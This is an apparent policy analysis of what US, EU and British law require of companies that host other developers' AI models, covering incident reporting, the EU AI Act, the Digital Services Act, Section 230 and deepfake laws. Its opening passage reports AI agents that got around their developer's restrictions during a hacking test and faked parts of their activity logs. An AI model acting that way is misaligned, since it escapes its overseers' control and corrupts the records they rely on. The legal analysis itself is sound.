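OpenAI apparently did not have to report any of this to California. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) goes through that category's conditions. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. The break-in happened during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk.

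At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger but doesn't settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. California's attorney general has opened an investigation, and OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

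Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't know whether an event meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, even though the report is meant to start that investigation. Hugging Face was in an even worse position to report, because it is not a frontier developer and could not have named the model involved during the first week of its investigation.

The EU code would probably have fitted the incident better, because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear how the code treats a model that its developer uses only internally.

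### A planned attack, step by step

Suppose staff at a managed service in the US have read flagged prompts and are sure that five accounts are using another company's frontier model to prepare an attack on a water company. People are directing the model, and the attack hasn't happened yet.

Under SB 53 the host has no duty to report, because it did not train the model. The developer must report only critical safety incidents, and there has not been one, because the plan hasn't hurt anyone and a model that follows its user's instructions hasn't deceived its developer. SB 53 might not apply even if the attack went ahead and caused $2 billion in damage. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight", and here people were in charge. New York's law will have the same gap.

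European law could apply after a successful attack. If the water supply failed, a developer that had signed the code would have to report within two days of learning that its model was involved. But only the host has seen the prompts, so the two-day period may never start unless the host, the police or the water company tells the developer.

The host may still warn people. If the five accounts look stolen, it should tell their real owners at once, and its contracts or data protection law may require it to. If the customers are the attackers, the host would do better to suspend their accounts before emailing them for an explanation, because the email would alert them.

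The host may also tell the police and the water company. US privacy law limits when online services can hand over the contents of customers' communications, with an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. That exception would probably cover a plan to poison the water but not a plan to steal billing records. In the case of theft, the host could still give the water company a general warning about the weakness the attackers meant to use, without quoting any prompts.

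The host could report the incident through the website that Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center offers to both developers and the public. But the law requires the state to review developers' reports and only allows it to review the public's. A report from Amazon about Claude would apparently have the same status as one from any member of the public, even though Amazon might be the only company with the evidence.

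Telling the developer would often do the most good, because the developer could fix the weakness for every host at once. The host needs to send only a description of the technique, without customers' names or full prompts, but none of these laws requires it to do so.

### Warnings between hosts and developers

Contracts could require such warnings, but hosts and developers keep most of their agreements with each other private. The terms they do publish mainly cover what customers must do. For example, it is unclear whether Microsoft has promised to tell xAI or Meta when it catches a customer breaking their usage rules.

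Under its arrangement for Claude Fable, AWS now shares none of the flagged traffic with Anthropic, which could keep a warning from reaching Anthropic. AWS could still describe a new jailbreak in general terms, but neither company has said publicly whether it does.

A developer that finds a fault can easily contact the few hosts that sell its closed model, as Anthropic did when it asked AWS to withdraw Fable in June. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running it. It can post a notice on the model's page, but a host that downloaded the weights a year ago has little reason to look there.

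Most existing channels for sharing incident information were not built for hosts. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, has an entry on the Hugging Face break-in, but it compiles news reports, so it can't give early warning. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a system that financial regulators already use. That would help state officials, but it would not by itself get any information to hosts.

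Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Amazon, Google and Microsoft, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. But these companies belong to it because they develop advanced models themselves, so a router or a small managed service that only runs other companies' models would not qualify.

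## What does European Union law require of a host?

Two European Union laws could make some of the voluntary practices of hosts legally required. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats AI as a product and assigns duties to the companies that make, sell and use it. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers companies that transmit or store other people's information and sets out when they are liable for it. Neither law has a category for companies that host other companies' models, so a host has to work out which existing categories it fits.

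### The roles in the AI Act

The AI Act separates models from AI systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds what people need in order to use it, such as a chat page. The Act defines four main roles:

- A provider develops or commissions a model or system and puts it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges.
- An importer is a company in the EU that first markets a system bearing the name of a company from outside it.
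- A distributor is any other company in the supply chain that makes a system available in the EU.
- A deployer uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

The AI Act's importer and distributor roles apply only to AI systems. For a bare model, one not built into a system, the only one of these roles that applies is provider, and the provider is normally the developer. The Act therefore seems to give no role to a managed service that sells access to a bare model under the developer's name, a repository that stores the model's files, or a router that passes on requests.

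Providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, have extra duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 calculations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that a model is among the most capable, and its provider must also assess and reduce serious risks. Under Article 2 of the Act, reprinted in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these duties apply wherever the provider is based, so they cover Moonshot AI even though it is in China.

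The provider of a model is the company responsible for first making it available in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists APIs, downloads and cloud services as ways of doing this, and *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, adds uploads to a public hub or repository. A developer that uploads its model to another company's repository remains the provider, so the repository doesn't take on that role, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

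The Act also gives a host that only serves a model no clear right to the model's documentation. A provider must give documents on the model's abilities and limits to companies that intend to build it into their own systems, and such a host isn't one of them. The Act doesn't require the host to check that the documents exist, either. Providers of open-source models don't have to supply these documents unless the model is among the most capable. Under the guidelines, a licence that sets a threshold for the number of users isn't open source. Meta's Llama licence sets one, so Meta apparently can't use this exemption.

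### When a host becomes a provider

A host that retrains a model could become the provider of the altered version. The Commission's test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the calculations used to train the original. If a developer used 3 × 10^24 calculations, a host would have to use more than 10^24 of its own to meet the test. Rounding the weights to 4 bits or adding a system prompt takes far fewer.

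Removing a model's refusals also takes far less computing power than the threshold. A person who uploads a version of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed probably doesn't become its provider, and neither does Hugging Face. Z.ai remains the provider of the original but had no part in the alteration. The threshold spares thousands of small developers from paperwork, as the Commission intended, but because it is based on computing power rather than danger, someone can remove every safeguard from a model without anyone having a duty to assess the result.

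Under the guidelines, a developer can clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU market to avoid being the provider when other companies use its model there. A company that builds the model into a system and sells that system there anyway becomes the model's provider. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, the guidelines don't explain how a developer has to state the exclusion. Meta's ban on EU customers for its image-reading Llama models doesn't look unequivocal, because it exempts end users.

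It's less clear what happens if a host ignores an exclusion and sells EU customers access to the bare model. The host would be the first to make the model available there, but it didn't develop it, which the definition of a provider requires. The Commission would probably still hold the host responsible, because otherwise nobody would be. A cautious host would check the developer's licence before offering a model to European customers.

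A host is more likely to become a provider if it adds its own interface. Many Hugging Face model pages have a widget, turned on by default for public models, that lets visitors try the model in their browser. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) argues that in some of these cases Hugging Face could be both provider and deployer, although it has no control over the model. It would then have to make sure that computers could identify generated images as artificial. Providers of systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to do this. Hugging Face could itself add a detectable mark to a widget's output, whichever model produced it.

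The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or prices health insurance. A host becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A host can also have duties as a supplier. If the insurer builds a pricing tool for health policies on a model from Foundry, the insurer is the tool's provider. It must agree in writing with whoever supplies the model or related services on the information, technical access and help the insurer needs to comply. Microsoft would probably count as a supplier. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made failure to reach such an agreement a breach that can lead to fines. This could be the most useful part of the Act for customers, because it gives them grounds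 to ask for a host's settings, version records and test results.

A host that sells someone else's finished high-risk system may only have to check its paperwork. If a cloud marketplace sold a recruitment tool as a distributor, it would have to check that the tool had the EU's CE mark, a declaration of conformity and instructions. It would have to withhold the tool if it had reason to think the tool broke the rules. An importer must also check that the provider has assessed the system and written the technical documentation.

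Gorwa and Veale warned in 2023 that treating online marketplaces as distributors would put the Act in "a head-on collision" with the rules that protect them from liability for what users upload. A distributor has to check a product before selling it, while a platform can usually wait for a complaint before it acts.

The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as recruitment and insurance now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. The amendments did not change the dates for the general-purpose model duties, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

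### The ban on undressing tools

The same amendments banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced that day. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

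A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended for making such material. A provider can also break it with a general image tool if the tool foreseeably and repeatably makes such material without significant technical changes and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

The ban applies to systems, so it doesn't directly cover a bare model or a LoRA file on a repository. It covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not passing on a system that another company has already marketed, so distributors seem to fall outside it. A teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate at home also seems to fall outside it, because the Act doesn't treat private users as deployers, although criminal law may apply to them.

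Hugging Face's Spaces are a harder case because each one is a working application. Most of the image models that AI Forensics tested undressed a woman after one plain request, which looks foreseeable and repeatable. The Space's author is the obvious provider, but a hobbyist may not qualify because the Act covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether free or paid.

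A regulator could try to hold Hugging Face responsible instead, because it hosts the page and usually supplies the computers. Under the amendments' explanatory text, providers that keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a web interface, are expected to do more about misuse. But the regulator would first have to show that Hugging Face, rather than the author, was the provider. The text also lists abuse detection and notice and action among the possible safeguards, so a good complaints process might count in Hugging Face's favour.

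Critics disagreed about whether the ban would be too narrow or too broad. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes AI Forensics' findings as evidence that the ban would miss tools further up the supply chain than apps. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German non-profit, worried that the ban would restrict open-source AI too much. It wanted providers that took proper precautions to be protected if someone else misused or jailbroke their system.

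The final text partly matches AlgorithmWatch's position. It requires only measures that are reasonable for the particular system, taking into account how the provider released it, but providers must still plan for foreseeable jailbreaks. It is unclear how much this requires of someone who publishes an image tool on a repository. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices do not cover the new ban.

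### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, by contrast, limits hosts' liability. It defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by a user, at that user's request. Such a service isn't liable for illegal information it doesn't know about, as long as it acts quickly to remove or block the information after finding out. In a claim for damages, it can also lose this protection if it ignores facts that make the illegality obvious.

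EU countries can't order a host to monitor everything it stores or to search generally for illegal activity. A host may search voluntarily without automatically losing its exemption from liability, though it must act on what it finds. This protection reduces a host's incentive to avoid searching but doesn't remove it.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes the Act's duties as tiered. Every service that can use the exemptions must provide a contact point and be open about how it moderates. Hosting services must also let anyone report illegal content, decide on each report carefully, and explain to users why they restricted their material.

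Online platforms, which spread users' information to the public, have more duties than other hosts. They must offer an internal appeals process, cooperate with outside dispute bodies, give priority to reports from approved organisations, and suspend users who often post obviously illegal material. The smallest companies are exempt from these duties. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated "very large". It must then assess the risks its service creates, reduce them, and pay for independent audits.

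Model weights are probably "information" in this sense, because they are data that a repository's user supplies and asks the host to store. It is harder to say when weights are illegal. The Act's definition covers information that breaks the law in itself or through its connection with an illegal activity, product or service. A court that followed the Munich ruling on song lyrics could find that a model contains an illegal copy. A model with nothing unlawful inside it might still meet the definition because of what people use it for, but no court appears to have decided this.

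The definition also connects the two laws. If a Space breaks the AI Act's ban, its page offers an illegal product or service, so the page and its files could count as illegal content. Anyone could then report them to Hugging Face, which would risk liability if it did nothing. The ban could therefore affect a repository that is neither a provider nor a deployer.

Hugging Face's public hub fits the Digital Services Act's definition of an online platform, since it stores users' models and offers them to anyone. The company is also well above the size limit for the small-company exemption. It is uncertain whether the hub could qualify as a "very large" platform, because the company reports more than 18 million users worldwide, while the Act counts monthly users in the EU, including visitors without accounts. The Commission does not appear to have designated it as one.

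A managed service has a weaker claim to the exemption. Microsoft chooses the models it sells directly, agrees terms with their developers and runs them under its own contracts. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice held that a marketplace loses the exemption if it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of or control over the offers, for example by promoting them. Microsoft's role in selling Grok seems more active than that. The model's answers also weaken the claim, because Microsoft's machines create them and no user gave them to Microsoft to store. Losing the exemption doesn't make Microsoft liable, because someone would still have to show that it had broken another law.

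The table gives the most likely reading of both laws for each arrangement.

| What the host does | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sells access to another developer's model | Usually no role, but may have to help customers that build high-risk systems | Exemption doubtful |
| Offers its own chat or image page | Arguably provider of a system | Exemption doubtful for what the model generates |
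| Rents machines to a customer that supplies the weights | Usually no role | Hosting service, but not an online platform |
| Stores files and offers them to the public | Usually no role | Hosting service and online platform |
| Routes requests to other hosts | Usually no role | Exemption for transmission doubtful, because the router chooses who receives the request |

In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that an online marketplace could not use the hosting exemption to escape its duties under data protection law. The marketplace had carried a false advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. A woman whose face someone used to tune a model might make a similar argument against the repository hosting it, if the court accepted that the model's weights contained her personal data.

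### One notice under both laws

Suppose a teacher in Spain learns that a LoRA on a repository makes fake nude pictures of her. She fills in the repository's form with the file's web address, an explanation of why it is illegal, her name and email, and a statement that she believes the report is accurate. The repository must confirm that it received her report.

A notice gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the model's page carries the teacher's name and nude sample pictures, the host should see it easily. It can delete the pictures at once and then decide about the weights. If the page is called "Test model" and has no pictures, the host can't tell much from it. The teacher could help by supplying an output and the settings that produced it, but she may have only a friend's word that the model exists.

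The host could run the model to check, but that might itself create an illegal image. It could ask for her explicit consent to a test, or see whether the model reproduces her face in an ordinary portrait. If the model depicted a child, the host should call the police instead of running its own test, unless national law clearly allowed one.

The host then has to decide whether a tool for making illegal images is itself illegal. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, the publishing of sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. It mainly targets the images rather than the models that can make them. The host can avoid this question by removing the model under its own terms, which the Digital Services Act allows as long as the host applies those terms fairly.

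If the host removes the file, it must tell the uploader what it did, which facts and rule it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. It must also tell the teacher the outcome. On an online platform, both she and the uploader have at least six months to appeal. The exemption requires the host to act quickly but doesn't set a deadline in hours for the removal.

A host has no general duty to look for copies of an illegal model that the uploader has posted under other names. But in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice let national courts order a host to remove identical information wherever it appeared on the service. A court could presumably order the same for a model, and the host could find the copies by comparing hashes. If the uploader keeps posting obviously illegal models, the platform must issue a warning and then temporarily suspend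 the account. If the models copied in bulk from Civitai were obviously illegal, Hugging Face's failure to close the accounts that copied them would be hard to defend under this rule.

The AI Act would add little to the teacher's case. A LoRA of one person's face is neither a general-purpose model nor a complete system, so the ban doesn't directly apply to it. If the uploader had built the LoRA into a Space, she could also complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. Gorwa and Veale note that EU market surveillance rules let such authorities order takedowns and oblige intermediaries to cooperate, so an authority could require Hugging Face to help even if it wasn't the provider.

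Her position would be worse if someone had made the pictures with an app that used a managed service. The host may not have stored them, and she may not know which company ran the model. She could report the pictures to the site that published them, but neither law gives her a clear way to make the managed service find and block the customer.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined a repository or managed service under either law for hosting another company's model. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images by the Commission, the Irish data protection authority and two British regulators. The Commission is investigating X and its chatbot Grok, which belong to the same corporate group, so the case won't settle what a company must do when it hosts someone else's model. The closest thing to a formal complaint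 against a host came when the French children's commissioner referred AI Forensics' findings on Hugging Face.

The Commission is also asking Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to limit undressing tools, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *EU ban on AI tools that make nonconsensual sexual deepfakes takes effect* (2026), which summarises a Courthouse News report. The summary doesn't mention any model host. Regulators already have strong powers over the app stores and social networks they have designated as very large platforms, so it makes sense to start there. But many of the models behind undressing apps come from repositories, which have not yet received the same attention.

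Gorwa and Veale argued that the AI Act does not treat model marketplaces as important targets, and this is still largely true after the 2026 amendments. They suggested rules for these companies on handling complaints, due process and transparency, many of which already apply to repositories under the Digital Services Act. The larger gap is for managed services, which can do the most to stop misuse but usually have no role under the AI Act and fit poorly into the Digital Services Act's rules on stored information.

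The Commission's AI Office and national authorities also split enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office alone enforces it for most systems whose model and application come from the same corporate group, and for AI built into very large platforms. National authorities handle most of the rest. If Hugging Face were the provider of an application built on Z.ai's model, the case would go to a national authority. After a sale of Hugging Face to Nvidia, a case about a Hugging Face application built on an Nvidia model would probably go to the AI Office.

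In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban on undressing tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Victims in those countries can still send a notice to a repository, which must respond even if the national AI authority isn't ready.

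## What do the United States, Britain and China require of hosts?

American law gives hosts more protection than duties. The main federal rule dates from 1996, and Congress has since added a few narrow duties. California has gone further, with one law that names repositories and another that can apply to many of the companies that keep a deepfake site running. Britain relies on a new criminal offence and its online safety law. China comes closest to requiring checks before listing, although it assigns them to app stores.

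### Section 230 and the words a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on a forum, the neighbour can sue the writer but generally not the forum. An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a service has no immunity for material it helped create.

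Section 230 fits a repository well, because the uploader supplies both the weights and the model's page. If a woman sued Hugging Face for distributing a LoRA of her face, the company would probably invoke Section 230 in its defence. The immunity doesn't cover federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. A 1998 copyright law protects a site that stores users' material if the site meets several conditions, including removing material promptly after a valid notice.

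Managed services are in a weaker position. Suppose the insurer's assistant wrongly tells a policyholder that a local garage owner has a fraud conviction, and the garage owner sues Microsoft. Microsoft could argue that the words came from other people, because the developer supplied the weights, the insurer wrote the instructions and the policyholder typed the question. The garage owner would reply that the sentence did not exist until Microsoft's machines produced it, and that partial responsibility is enough.

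When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 does not protect text written by AI, because writing it goes beyond selecting or analysing other people's content. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it doesn't cover generative AI. People who disagree cite search engines, which have kept their immunity when they display extracts from other people's pages. That comparison fits a chatbot that quotes a web page accurately, but not one that makes up a criminal conviction.

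No appeals court appears to have settled the question. A host can argue, as a developer can't, that it didn't train the model. Courts often ask whether a service made a "material contribution" to what was unlawful about the content, a test from a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com. A court might treat running someone else's weights as such a contribution, or as providing a neutral tool. Microsoft also shapes Grok 4.1's answers with its own safety prompt. If a court counted that prompt as a material contribution, other hosts would have a reason not to add safeguards.

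A host without immunity isn't automatically liable. The garage owner would still have to prove defamation, and it would be hard to show that Microsoft was at fault for one false sentence among millions. Some plaintiffs instead argue that the AI service is a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. The claims against Google relied partly on the cloud computing it had supplied. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a cloud supplier shares liability.

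### The Take It Down Act

In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026 "covered platforms" must also let victims request removal, take the image down within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

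A covered platform is a public service that mainly provides a forum for user-generated content, or one that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images as part of its business. Civitai probably qualifies, since its users post many pictures. Bedrock doesn't meet the first part of the definition because it isn't a forum. Whether Hugging Face qualifies is less clear. Its users upload nearly everything on the site, but the Act's examples of user content are messages, videos, images, games and audio files, and a court might see a software repository as something else.

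Even on a covered platform, the removal duty applies only to a "visual depiction", and a file of weights is not one in any ordinary sense. If the teacher who found a LoRA of herself lived in Ohio instead of Spain, she could get the nude sample pictures removed from the model's page within two days. But the site could leave the LoRA up, and anyone could use it to make new pictures. In Spain, she could at least argue under the EU's Digital Services Act that the file is illegal too.

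### AB 853, California's rule for repositories

AB 853 (2025) amended the *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, to add a rule specifically for sites that distribute models. From 1 January 2027, hosting platforms may not "knowingly" offer a generative AI system that fails to place certain disclosures in its output. Under the act, a hosting platform is a website or application from which Californians can download a system's source code or weights, for free or for a fee. That covers Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, but not a managed service that offers no downloads.

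The main disclosure is a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio. As far as feasible, the mark must include the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Developers must also offer users a visible label. These duties began in August 2026 and apply only to developers whose systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users.

It's unclear how the rule for repositories fits with that threshold. On a narrow reading, the rule covers only models whose developers have to place disclosures, so a repository could keep offering a hobbyist's unmarked image generator. On a literal reading, it covers every generative system that doesn't place them. The Act counts text generators as generative systems, so the literal reading would ban language models for lacking marks that the Act doesn't require of them. A court would probably prefer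 the narrow reading, under which the rule wouldn't apply to most of what a repository stores.

Weights may also be unable to "place" a mark, because separate software often adds it after the model has made the picture. The original release of Stable Diffusion worked this way, and a user could stop the marking by deleting a line of code. A repository could list a model together with software that marks its output, but someone who downloaded both could quickly remove the marking.

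The Act doesn't require repositories to test models, and they have little reason to, because they break the law only if they knowingly offer a non-compliant one. The penalty is also small, at $5,000 per violation, and only the attorney general or a city or county's lawyers can sue. Each day in breach counts as a separate violation for developers, large online platforms and camera makers, but the clause doesn't mention hosting platforms. A social network that broke the rules that apply to it for 100 days could therefore owe $500,000, while a repository that offered one non-compliant model for 100 days might owe $5,000, unless a court counted every download as a violation.

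The Act may affect managed services through their contracts. A developer above the threshold that licenses its system to another company must require the licensee to keep the hidden mark working. If the developer learns that the licensee has disabled the mark, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Microsoft would presumably be such a licensee if it ran a popular image generator for another developer.

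California has already amended the Act. The amendment, which the governor signed on 30 September, changes the duties of large online platforms but not the rule for repositories (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026). Another bill, SB 1000, would affect repositories more. Its June version would drop the million-user threshold and the visible label, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). Every developer of an image, video or audio generator would then have to mark its output, so repositories would have to consider thousands of small models even on the narrow reading. SB 1000 was not yet law in late August, when the legislature passed AB 2713 with a summary that still listed the threshold as existing law.

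TechNet, a technology trade group, told the committee that SB 1000 put the burden of policing licensees on developers. It wanted licensees to be directly responsible instead. For managed services, that would replace a contractual duty with one the state could enforce.

### AB 621 and the suppliers of deepfake sites

California's AB 621, in force since January 2026, can also apply to hosts. The state already let people sue those who made or shared sexual deepfakes of them, and the new law lets them sue anyone who knowingly facilitates the abuse or recklessly helps with it. If a company provides services that keep a deepfake pornography site running, it has 30 days to stop once it has evidence of what the site does. After that, the law presumes that the company is knowingly helping.

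This law could apply to a repository, a managed service or a company that rents out machines, because it depends on the customer's business, not the kind of host. If a city attorney sent Amazon proof that one of its customers sold fake nudes, Amazon could no longer say it only supplied computing. Evidence about the customer would be enough, so Amazon wouldn't have to read anyone's prompts.

AB 621 probably does little about general-purpose tools, because it targets services that exist to make sexual deepfakes. Most of the image-editing Spaces that AI Forensics found on Hugging Face didn't present themselves that way. Thirty days is also a long time for victims, and a site's owner could use that time to move to another host.

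### Has federal law overridden California's?

Congress does not appear to have passed any law that overrides AB 853 or AB 621. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some funding. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

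Section 230 is a more immediate threat, because it overrides state laws that conflict with it. In August 2025, a federal judge ruled that it conflicted with AB 2655, a 2024 law that required large platforms to remove certain deepfakes before elections. The legislature's analysis of SB 1000 notes that legal proceedings have blocked AB 2655. A repository could make the same argument against AB 621 if the illegal images, or the model that made them, came entirely from its users. California could answer that AB 621 punishes a company for continuing to supply a business it knows is unlawful, and doesn't treat the company as the publisher of anything. No court seems to have ruled on these arguments.

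### The White House Accord

The most prominent federal initiative of 2026 is voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list under its parent company, SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee everyone involved.

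The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord also has no penalties, and Trump called it morally binding.

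Google was the only one of the three big cloud hosts to sign the accord. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other companies agreed to it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), but neither company signed. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI had agreed in May to let the US government test powerful models, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026). Nvidia's signature would matter for repositories if its purchase of Hugging Face goes through, although the accord has no commitments about storing other people's models.

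The reported terms do not mention models that a company hosts for others. The accord addresses companies "training and deploying" frontier models and refers to what "their models" might do. Google deploys Claude on its Agent Platform, in the ordinary sense of the word, but Anthropic trained it. If the accord covers only models that a company both trains and deploys, Google's auditor could examine Gemini and ignore every other model in the catalogue.

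The gap is smaller for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. These companies have promised to audit their own controls, and those audits could benefit customers wherever they buy the models. But an audit of Anthropic wouldn't cover how well AWS's staff review flagged traffic from Claude Fable. Mistral AI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not sign, and nobody has promised to audit the controls on their models, even when an American host runs them.

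### The customer checks that never arrived

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. They would also have had to report foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. The proposal was based on a 2021 order by President Trump on hackers' use of American servers, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reporting requirement for training.

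The department took public comments until the end of April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement. The 2021 order stayed in effect, so a later administration could return to the identity checks without a new law.

The rule would have missed much of what hosts now sell. It defined cloud infrastructure as computing on which customers can run software that the provider has not chosen in advance. That covers a rented machine, where a customer can load any weights. But a customer who sends prompts to Claude on Bedrock is using a model that Amazon has already chosen and installed, so that service might have fallen outside the definition. A foreign group would have had to identify itself to train its own hacking model, but perhaps not to use someone else's.

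### When a government wants a model gone

Governments can also influence which models hosts offer without passing a law on hosting, because they are large customers. In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to use its buying power against Anthropic.

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a risk to the military supply chain. Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all military contractors, so this ban, taken literally, would have forced them to drop Claude.

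None of them did. After the department issued the formal designation in March, Microsoft said that its lawyers had studied it and that Claude could stay available to every customer except the department. Google and Amazon also kept Claude available for work unrelated to defence. Microsoft supported Anthropic in court as well. In early rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a parallel designation.

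The objecting customer was entitled to keep Claude out of its own contracts. The hosts did that and left other customers' access unchanged. That seems the right way to handle such a demand, but it took large legal departments and a lot of bargaining power. A small host that depended on one government contract might have immediately removed the model for everyone.

Many American agencies and states have banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app from official devices, mainly because it sends data to China. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that Microsoft didn't let its employees use the app because of worries about data and propaganda. Microsoft was selling DeepSeek's R1 model on Azure at the time. The two positions are consistent because a model running on Microsoft's machines doesn't send prompts to DeepSeek. Hosting R1 on Azure doesn't remove any bias or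 weakness from its training, but Smith told the senators that Microsoft had altered the model to remove some harmful effects.

Amazon also added models by DeepSeek and Alibaba to Bedrock in 2025. No federal rule appears to have required a host to remove a Chinese open-weight model. If a rule did require this of American hosts, the files would still be available on foreign sites.

The US government has more direct power over an American developer. Anthropic cited an export control order when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and that order took the model off Bedrock. The campaign against the company that spring had failed to do so.

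### Britain

In Britain, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, possess or supply an AI image generator designed to create child sexual abuse material. The offence covers programs and other electronic files made or adapted to create such images, so it could apply to a LoRA file even though the file cannot produce a picture without a separate model.

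The new offence avoids much of the uncertainty that Gorwa and Veale found in the older ban on data "capable of conversion" into an indecent image. A prosecutor has to show what somebody made or adapted the file for, so a general image model isn't covered merely because a criminal could misuse it. A model with its safeguards removed is a difficult case, because its uploader may have removed every refusal without having child abuse in mind, yet it could work just as well for an abuser as a model built for the purpose.

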